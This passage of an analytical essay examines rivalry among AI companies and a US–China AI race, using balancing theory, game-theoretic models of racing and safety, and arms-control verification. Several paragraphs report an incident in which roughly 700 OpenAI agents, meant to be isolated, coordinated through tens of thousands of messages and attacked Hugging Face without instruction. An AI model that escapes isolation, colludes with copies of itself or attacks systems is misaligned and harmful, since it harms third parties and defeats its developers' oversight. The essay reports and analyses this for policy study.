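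OpenAI kept Google from having the field to itself, but adding a competitor sped up the race. Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA but was reluctant to release it widely. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google launched a rival chatbot within four months and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Someone else would probably have built a popular chatbot eventually, so OpenAI may have brought the race forward by a few years rather than caused it.

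OpenAI then provoked competitors of its own, again started by people who distrusted a leading developer. Dario Amodei left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, and Amazon had put billions of dollars behind it by the time Fortune published *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Musk founded xAI in 2023.

### Does Anthropic expect to be the only company left?

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's success was causing more alarm than any other developer's. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025.

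That August the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that, according to several people he trusted, Amodei had said Anthropic might at some point be the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called this "completely false", and the company's communications chief called it nonsense. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight but added that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and found it believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim.

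Amodei replied on the broader question of who should control AI. He thinks the technology tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, because the best models need so much compute. He thinks open-weight models would help a little, but would mostly shift power to whoever had the most chips. He rejected Baker's view that regulation hands AI to a chosen few, and pointed to rules Anthropic had supported, such as a California law that he said exempts companies below $500 million. Kahn reports that Amodei also said a tendency to concentrate power was very different from only one or a few companies surviving.

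Baker's claim is hearsay, and Anthropic is nowhere near such a position. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, the company reportedly expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, less than a third of Walmart's annual revenue. Amodei's answer still wouldn't reassure a rival who reasoned as Eyre Crowe did about Germany, because a company building a technology it expects to concentrate power could become dominant without planning to.

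### The open-weights letter

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* describes a joint letter in July as the first coalition of the largest AI companies, "symbolically against Anthropic". The order of events suggests that the signatories were more worried about Washington:

- Around 20 July, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models.
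- On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.
- On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published the letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face.
- Over the following weekend Google and OpenAI joined, although both sell mostly closed models.
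- On 27 July Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.
- By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to the Microsoft copy of the letter. They included Amazon, SpaceX and Baker's own firm, Atreides Management, but not Anthropic.

The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, and distinguish ordinary distillation from theft. They mentioned neither Anthropic nor China. They warned against leaving critical technology with "a few providers", but that phrase applies to OpenAI and Google, which both signed, as well as to Anthropic.

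In his reply on the Anthropic website, Amodei also agreed with much of the letter, including that open models increase competition and give customers more control. But he objected to the claim that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to respond. He wanted developers to be required to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

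Many signatories would gain if Anthropic had to charge less. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic* points out that software companies such as ServiceNow and DoorDash would get a very capable model without paying to develop it. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), business leaders had also been complaining about the price of closed models and the controls OpenAI and Anthropic build into them.

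Given those motives, Anthropic is probably among those the letter would hurt, but that doesn't mean the letter was aimed at it. The letter also fails the stricter test of balancing, because signing it required almost no sacrifice. OpenAI warned about open models and then endorsed them within days, which also suggests that the alliance is fairly loose.

The signatories may have got some of what they wanted. Benzinga mentions a report that the White House had told AI companies it would exempt open-weight models from planned safety tests, although Amodei understood the plan to cover open models near the frontier. Anthropic did not suffer much. It went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column hostile to the company.

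### Price cuts and lost access

Competitors with lower prices could hurt Anthropic more than any letter. The LessWrong essay on escape velocity treats Meta's "price war" as an early attempt by a large company to fight back. Mark Zuckerberg lent this reading some support when he argued that trusting a single benevolent power has not historically led to safe or good outcomes. Baker quoted that line against Amodei.

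But in almost any industry, a company that is behind has a reason to cut prices. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, so it can afford to sell AI cheaply while it looks for customers. Its low prices also put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and it didn't need any other company to cut prices with it. If Meta had the best model, it would probably charge more. This is normal competition, even if Zuckerberg also dislikes the idea of Anthropic winning.

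OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular coding tool, is even less like a coalition, because OpenAI acted alone and Cursor's owner, SpaceX, was not the leading developer. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Anthropic had done much the same in June 2025, when it cut most of the access that Windsurf, another coding tool, had to its models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

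Such cut-offs can still push customers away from the leaders. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that restrictions by Anthropic and the US government were speeding up companies' search for alternatives. A business that fears losing access can start using a second model within weeks, whereas a country needs decades to build its own chip industry.

### What governments can do to a leading company

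Unlike states, AI companies have governments above them, and one government can restrain a company faster than its competitors could agree on a plan.

Anthropic clashed with the US government twice in 2026. In February, the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a fight over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June, its Fable and Mythos models were cut off for nearly three weeks after a dispute with the White House about how serious a security vulnerability was, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

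The LessWrong essay presents these disputes as efforts to preserve the balance of power, but the Pentagon's motives seem to have been different. Segal describes its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an apparent bid to punish the company and intimidate others, and notes that the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use a powerful AI, and it made a deal with OpenAI almost immediately. A government trying to reduce the lead of the top AI companies would have had little reason to demand freer use of one leading developer's AI and then turn to another leading developer.

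The June restrictions fit the balancing account slightly better, because the government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the government cited security and soon lifted both restrictions, so it doesn't seem to have wanted to shrink either company.

Personal and political hostility may have contributed. Amodei once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" (Fortune, 2025), and Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it could easily follow. He has denied targeting the company.

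The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is also investigating AI developers. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Little else is publicly known about the Commission's motives. An inquiry into the whole industry is weak evidence of a campaign against whichever company is ahead, although the inquiry could become such a campaign if the Commission found that a leading company had broken the law.

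Governments also have reasons to protect a leading company. American officials want the country to stay ahead of China, and an army that relies on a company's models will not want to cripple that company. If a company approached a decisive advantage, its government might prefer to take control of the company, and foreign governments would then face a dominant state.

### Why companies are not like states

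American competition law limits what rivals can do together. Google, OpenAI and Meta would probably break it if they agreed on prices to undercut Anthropic or organised a boycott by its suppliers. But they are generally free to lobby together, even when this would hurt a competitor. This may help explain why the largest joint action of 2026 was a letter to policymakers.

Courts can also protect the leader from the government. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked part of it, though an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Microsoft, which later promoted the open-weights letter, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A small state in a dispute with a great power has no court that can make the great power stop.

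Companies can merge, which states seldom do voluntarily. A merger removes the fear of what an ally will do afterwards, because the allies become one company with one set of owners. But it also leaves fewer competitors, so regulators might block it, and the merged company might become the next one that its competitors fear.

A company can also lose its lead when its staff leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless he returned, which he did within five days. No coalition could have taken a comparable share of a country's strength over a weekend. Staff who move also take ideas with them, which makes secrets hard to keep and helps trailing companies catch up.

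Shared owners and suppliers make a coalition less likely. Amazon still signed the open-weights letter, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) calls it Anthropic's largest investor. Google competes with Anthropic but also supplies it with chips and, according to court documents, owned about 14% of it in early 2025. With a stake of that size, Google would in effect recover 14 cents of every dollar of profit that Anthropic took from it. That is too little to stop Google from competing, but it makes Anthropic's success easier for Google to accept.

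Suppliers could in principle do more damage than any competitor, because Anthropic needs their chips and data centres, but they also earn money as it grows. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) examines "circular financing", in which suppliers invest in AI developers that then buy their products. A supplier that had invested in Anthropic would lose a customer and reduce the value of its investment if it cut Anthropic off.

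### Would copies of one AI work together better?

Large companies usually become less efficient as they grow, because managers lose track of what is happening and departments pursue their own aims. This gives smaller rivals a chance. The commenter on the LessWrong essay who expects copies of one company's AI to coordinate especially well thinks the copies could remove this disadvantage of size.

Another commenter adds that this would hold whether the AIs obeyed their developer or shared its values. Obedient copies could delegate work to one another, and copies with the same values could trust one another. If so, progress in making AI do what its developer wants would also help the largest developer grow.

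The attack on Hugging Face offers some early evidence that copies of an AI model can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone asking them to. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, most of them running on the same internal model, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files even though they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, but the other 500 or so did not. Nobody ran a comparable test with agents from several companies, which might have cooperated just as well.

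Thousands of copies of a model may also make the same mistake, such as misjudging a contract or overlooking a security flaw, which a group of different models would be more likely to catch. And a company's copies would not settle disputes among its founders, investors and managers. Such disputes have caused OpenAI more trouble than poor communication between departments.

Rivals can use copies too. In the earlier example, the leader has 40 units of power and its rivals can use 48. If copies make every company 20% more effective, the leader has 48 units and the rivals have 57.6, so the rivals keep the same proportional advantage. If copies instead make the leader 50% more effective, because a large company had more waste to remove, and the rivals only 10% more effective, the leader has 60 units and the rivals have 52.8.

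The argument therefore depends on how much more the leader gains than everyone else. Competitors could narrow the gap by merging or by all using the same model. But if the best model belonged to the leader, it could cut off their access.

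## Does racing leave the leader safer than restraint would?

AI companies can rely on courts and governments for much of their protection, but a state that leads in AI has to decide for itself whether to speed up or hold back. Most people who want the United States to race accept that racing is dangerous, but think that coming second, or trusting China to hold back too, would be worse.

### The case for racing

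In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

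Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would make AI safer. He expects the greatest danger to come when AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. A country two months ahead of its rival would have to rush through this period. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, or move much of its computing power from improving AI's capabilities to making it safe. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

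Aschenbrenner doesn't think a treaty could achieve the same thing. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated cuts in the 1980s, each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. If no country had any, one that secretly built a few could dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be as vulnerable to cheating as a world without nuclear weapons, because a few months of secret work might settle the race. He would instead negotiate with China once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology.

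In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes making the offer earlier and to more countries. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found joining more attractive than competing. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Pax Silica now does some of what he proposed, though it includes Qatar and the UAE, which are not democracies.

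In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for speed because AGI could end the dangerous uncertainty that comes before it, serving as "cognitive infrastructure" that improves prediction and reduces misunderstandings. Her argument doesn't require anyone to win the race. But this would work only if rivals believed the predictions, and a Chinese general has little reason to trust an American model that predicts the United States won't attack.

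Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is the most persuasive of these, but it depends on a bigger lead than the United States has. If American developers stopped for six months, their average lead of seven months would shrink to one. The lead might not last that long, since Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms from American companies.

Aschenbrenner's offer to China would also come at a dangerous time. China would have the most reason to attack when it was clear that the United States would win but before it had won, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. He concedes that the incentives to strike first would initially be "tremendous". If China accepted the offer, nothing would force the United States to keep its promise.

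### Do the premises of a race argue against it?

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises for the sake of argument, and argue that a race would then bring three dangers.

The first danger is war, because a government that expects a rival's AI project to leave it at that rival's mercy has reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a leader to avoid an attack. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence means, in which case there is no race. The leader might hide the project, but they think it would be too large to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security would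 stop spies from stealing the leader's work and ending its lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

The second danger is that the developer loses control of its AI. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, which would leave very little time to test ways to control it. So if AI can give a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more harmful and more likely.

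The third is concentrated power at home, which could make the United States authoritarian even if it defeated an authoritarian rival. The company, official or project leader who controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. A fast, secret project would also give Congress and the courts few chances to intervene.

Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose the race, since at most one country can win. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's assumption that it would use a lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its developers intended. They point out that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance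 that at least one would make the mistake would be 41%.

Some of these dangers are better supported than others. An open attack on a nuclear power seems unlikely, for the reasons Burdette and Demelash give, though sabotage is easier to imagine. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which is evidence that developers can lose control of today's models in limited ways. It is much weaker evidence about how hard superintelligence would be to control, a question on which Katzke and Futerman take no position. Their argument about power at home seems the strongest, because it follows almost directly from the idea of a decisive advantage.

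Holding back would not remove the last two dangers if someone built superintelligence later. It would help only if governments and developers used the extra time to learn how to control such a system and decide who should direct it.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The table uses the numbers from their example. Each pair lists the outcome's value to the United States first, then to China.

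| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. China faces the same choice. Both would like to end up both holding back, and neither would then want to switch to racing, but they can get stuck racing if they distrust each other.

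Suppose instead that racing alone was worth 12. The United States and China would then each do better by racing, whatever the other did. Both would race and get 1, although both could have had 10 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a country that was sure its rival would hold back would have even more to gain from racing.

In the trust dilemma, holding back can be a government's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will do the same. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold rises with the value of racing alone, to 17% if that value is 5 and 50% if it is 9. If it is 10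 or more, holding back is never better, even if the rival is certain to hold back.

The argument depends on how much a government expects to gain by racing when others don't. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments want only to survive. For such a government, winning the race can't be better than a safe world in which nobody races, and any danger along the way makes racing worse. The trust dilemma follows fairly easily from this assumption. A government that wants to dominate might reason differently.

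Suppose the government values a successful victory at 20 and a failed attempt at 0, where success means avoiding war, controlling the AI and preserving democracy. If it sees a 75% chance of managing each, its overall chance is 42%, and racing alone is worth 8.4. This is still a trust dilemma, but the government now needs to be about 39% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it is slightly more optimistic and sees an 80% chance of each, racing alone is worth 10.2 and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A president who expected to control the AI personally might not count the loss of democracy as a failure.

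Even a government that wanted only safety might think 10 was too high a value for mutual restraint. The restraint would have to last through changes of government, and small doubts about whether each new government would maintain it add up.

Fear can start a race even when no one wants to dominate. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%, so better information about China could prevent the race. Albert Einstein acted on a similar fear when he urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

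The trust dilemma is probably a good description of two governments that mainly fear each other and take the loss of control seriously. It is much less clear that the current governments fit this description. "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies a large reward for racing alone. China's public conduct fits restraint better, but a government that was behind might act the same way in public.

### When do competitors cut corners?

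A race could end in disaster even if nobody attacks anyone, because each side has a reason to neglect safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Two states are developing a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, with probability

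*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

for the first state. Here *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small difference in performance matters. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. If *m* is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning. If *m* is extremely large, the state with the better performance always wins.

The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely instead of it. It might be 0.1 for Britain if the United States won, and it would be close to 1 between bitter enemies.

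When the race is fully decisive and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.45 and an enmity of 0.9, it chooses 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster.

The leader can't choose a safety level above 0.5 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If it chose 0.6, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.15. That would give the laggard almost a 15% chance of a payoff of 1, which is better than the 0.06 it could expect from letting the leader win. At 0.5, the laggard would have to go below 0.05 to overtake, so it would expect less than the 0.05 it gets by letting the leader win.

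| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead allows more caution. But halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, and a leader that tries to increase its lead may make its rival more hostile. If the United States increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.4, and this made China fear an American victory so much that enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%, even if nobody formed a coalition against the United States or attacked it.

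Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners gains a state very little if success depends mostly on luck. They think this helps explain why physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. As that became clearer, the American government spent heavily on building one and kept its work secret.

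A race is more dangerous if the risk depends on the loser's caution as well as the winner's, for instance because both states run risky tests along the way. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival, so both are less careful.

### Is it safer for rivals to know more?

Kreps hopes that an open race would be safer than a secretive one. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, whether openness makes the race safer depends on how decisive the race is and what the states learn about their relative positions. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both neglect safety if they learn that they are close.

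In one of their worked cases, with an enmity of 0.9, openness about capabilities reduces the risk when *m* is below about 6 and increases it when *m* is higher. A technology that could give its first owner a decisive advantage might well have an *m* above that level. Openness would then help least in the kind of race Aschenbrenner describes, unless it came with an agreement to slow down.

The space race is one of their examples of a close contest in public view. President Eisenhower was in no great hurry to launch a satellite until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then sped up, failing in its first attempt in December and succeeding in January. This illustrates the model but doesn't test it very well, because Sputnik also embarrassed the government in front of voters, which could explain the faster pace.

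In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. They find that closing the gap between the leader and the laggard can make the race more or less dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on the risky technology while it is losing, and the danger falls if it catches up.

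A China that was seven months behind, hostile and short of chips might gamble rather than give up. American export controls would make the race safer if they left China so far behind that it gave up, but more dangerous if they left it close enough to gamble. The controls might also increase hostility. Nobody can measure hostility well enough to say which effect is larger, but a policy that leaves China frustrated and still capable seems the worst option.

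### What could reassure a rival?

In these models, a leader can lower enmity by making its victory less frightening, for example by promising limits on what it will do with AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is useful because officials on both sides can cite it, but neither country can check the other's software. A promise never to use AI against the other side's nuclear forces would be more reassuring but equally hard to check.

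A leader can also share access to the technology. Amodei's comparison with Atoms for Peace shows how this can go wrong. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Access to AI over the internet is easier to limit, which makes sharing safer for the leader but less reassuring to everyone else, because the leader can withdraw access at any time. American allies lost access to Mythos in this way in June 2026.

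Shared safety research has fewer drawbacks. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

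However, a state may take more risks with a technology that seems safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that this reaction can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors aren't yet using them. For example, if a new method cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 10%, a government that had held back might go ahead. Safety research still seems worth sharing, especially with a rival that would go ahead anyway, but a partial fix could do harm if governments mistook it for a complete one.

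Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why verification is so difficult. Inspectors have to see enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but what they see may help its rival attack it. To prove that it was not training a superintelligence, the United States might have to show Chinese inspectors where its largest data centres were, how they were connected and what they were running. China would then have a list of targets and perhaps a way to steal the models. If the United States showed less, China couldn't be sure that it was complying. The Soviet Union had the same objection to inspection under the Baruch Plan.

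The problem is worse for AI because civilian and military systems look alike and both companies and armies rely on them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore call for an "AI cartel". Leading states and companies would agree on standards that made military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved products and shut others out of their markets. This would make honest behaviour easier to prove, though a state could still cheat by running military work on civilian machines.

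Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone. They expect that building superintelligence would require the very largest data centres, which other countries can see from space. A ban also wouldn't take away anything economies already depend on, because nobody has built superintelligence. States could make inspection less risky by keeping these data centres separate from the ones that run their military AI.

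Their optimism seems a little too strong now. The companies that want to build superintelligence also sell AI to hundreds of millions of people, and they use the same data centres for both. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms and training spread over many sites would make a secret project easier to hide. Inspectors could still check the size of the largest training runs more easily than their purpose.

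The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent for that approach. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop the arms race. A limit on very large training runs might similarly slow the most visible work while researchers continued to look for more efficient methods.

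### Have companies and governments begun to slow down?

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman said he agreed and OpenAI would match the commitment.

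One company moved first and its main competitor followed, which is roughly how companies in a trust dilemma should behave. But the first step is the easiest. Evaluators inside a company can learn what it is building without giving that information to anyone who might attack it, so Coe and Vaynman's problem hardly arises. An agreement to slow down would require the companies to give up far more, and it might break American competition law unless the government approved it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Rendall and colleagues cite reports that Trump played down the calls for one.

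The commitments also do little to reassure China. An evaluator who reports to Anthropic or Washington can't tell Beijing whether the United States is close to a decisive advantage. China would need to see some of the results, and the American government might not want to share them. If only American companies slowed down, they might lose the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. The loss would matter less if the extra time produced methods of controlling AI that Chinese developers adopted too.

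After Trump met Xi that month, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

If American AI agents broke into a Chinese military network as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before China decided how to respond. The channel requires no inspections and reveals no secrets, so neither side gives up much by agreeing to it. But it works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

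The governments' September announcements do not limit what either can build. They aimed to hold their next exchange by November, when China was due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders in Shenzhen. A promise there to keep talking would add little. An agreement to notify each other before the largest training runs, or to let both countries' experts test some models for dangerous abilities, would be a better sign of restraint because it would require each side to reveal something.
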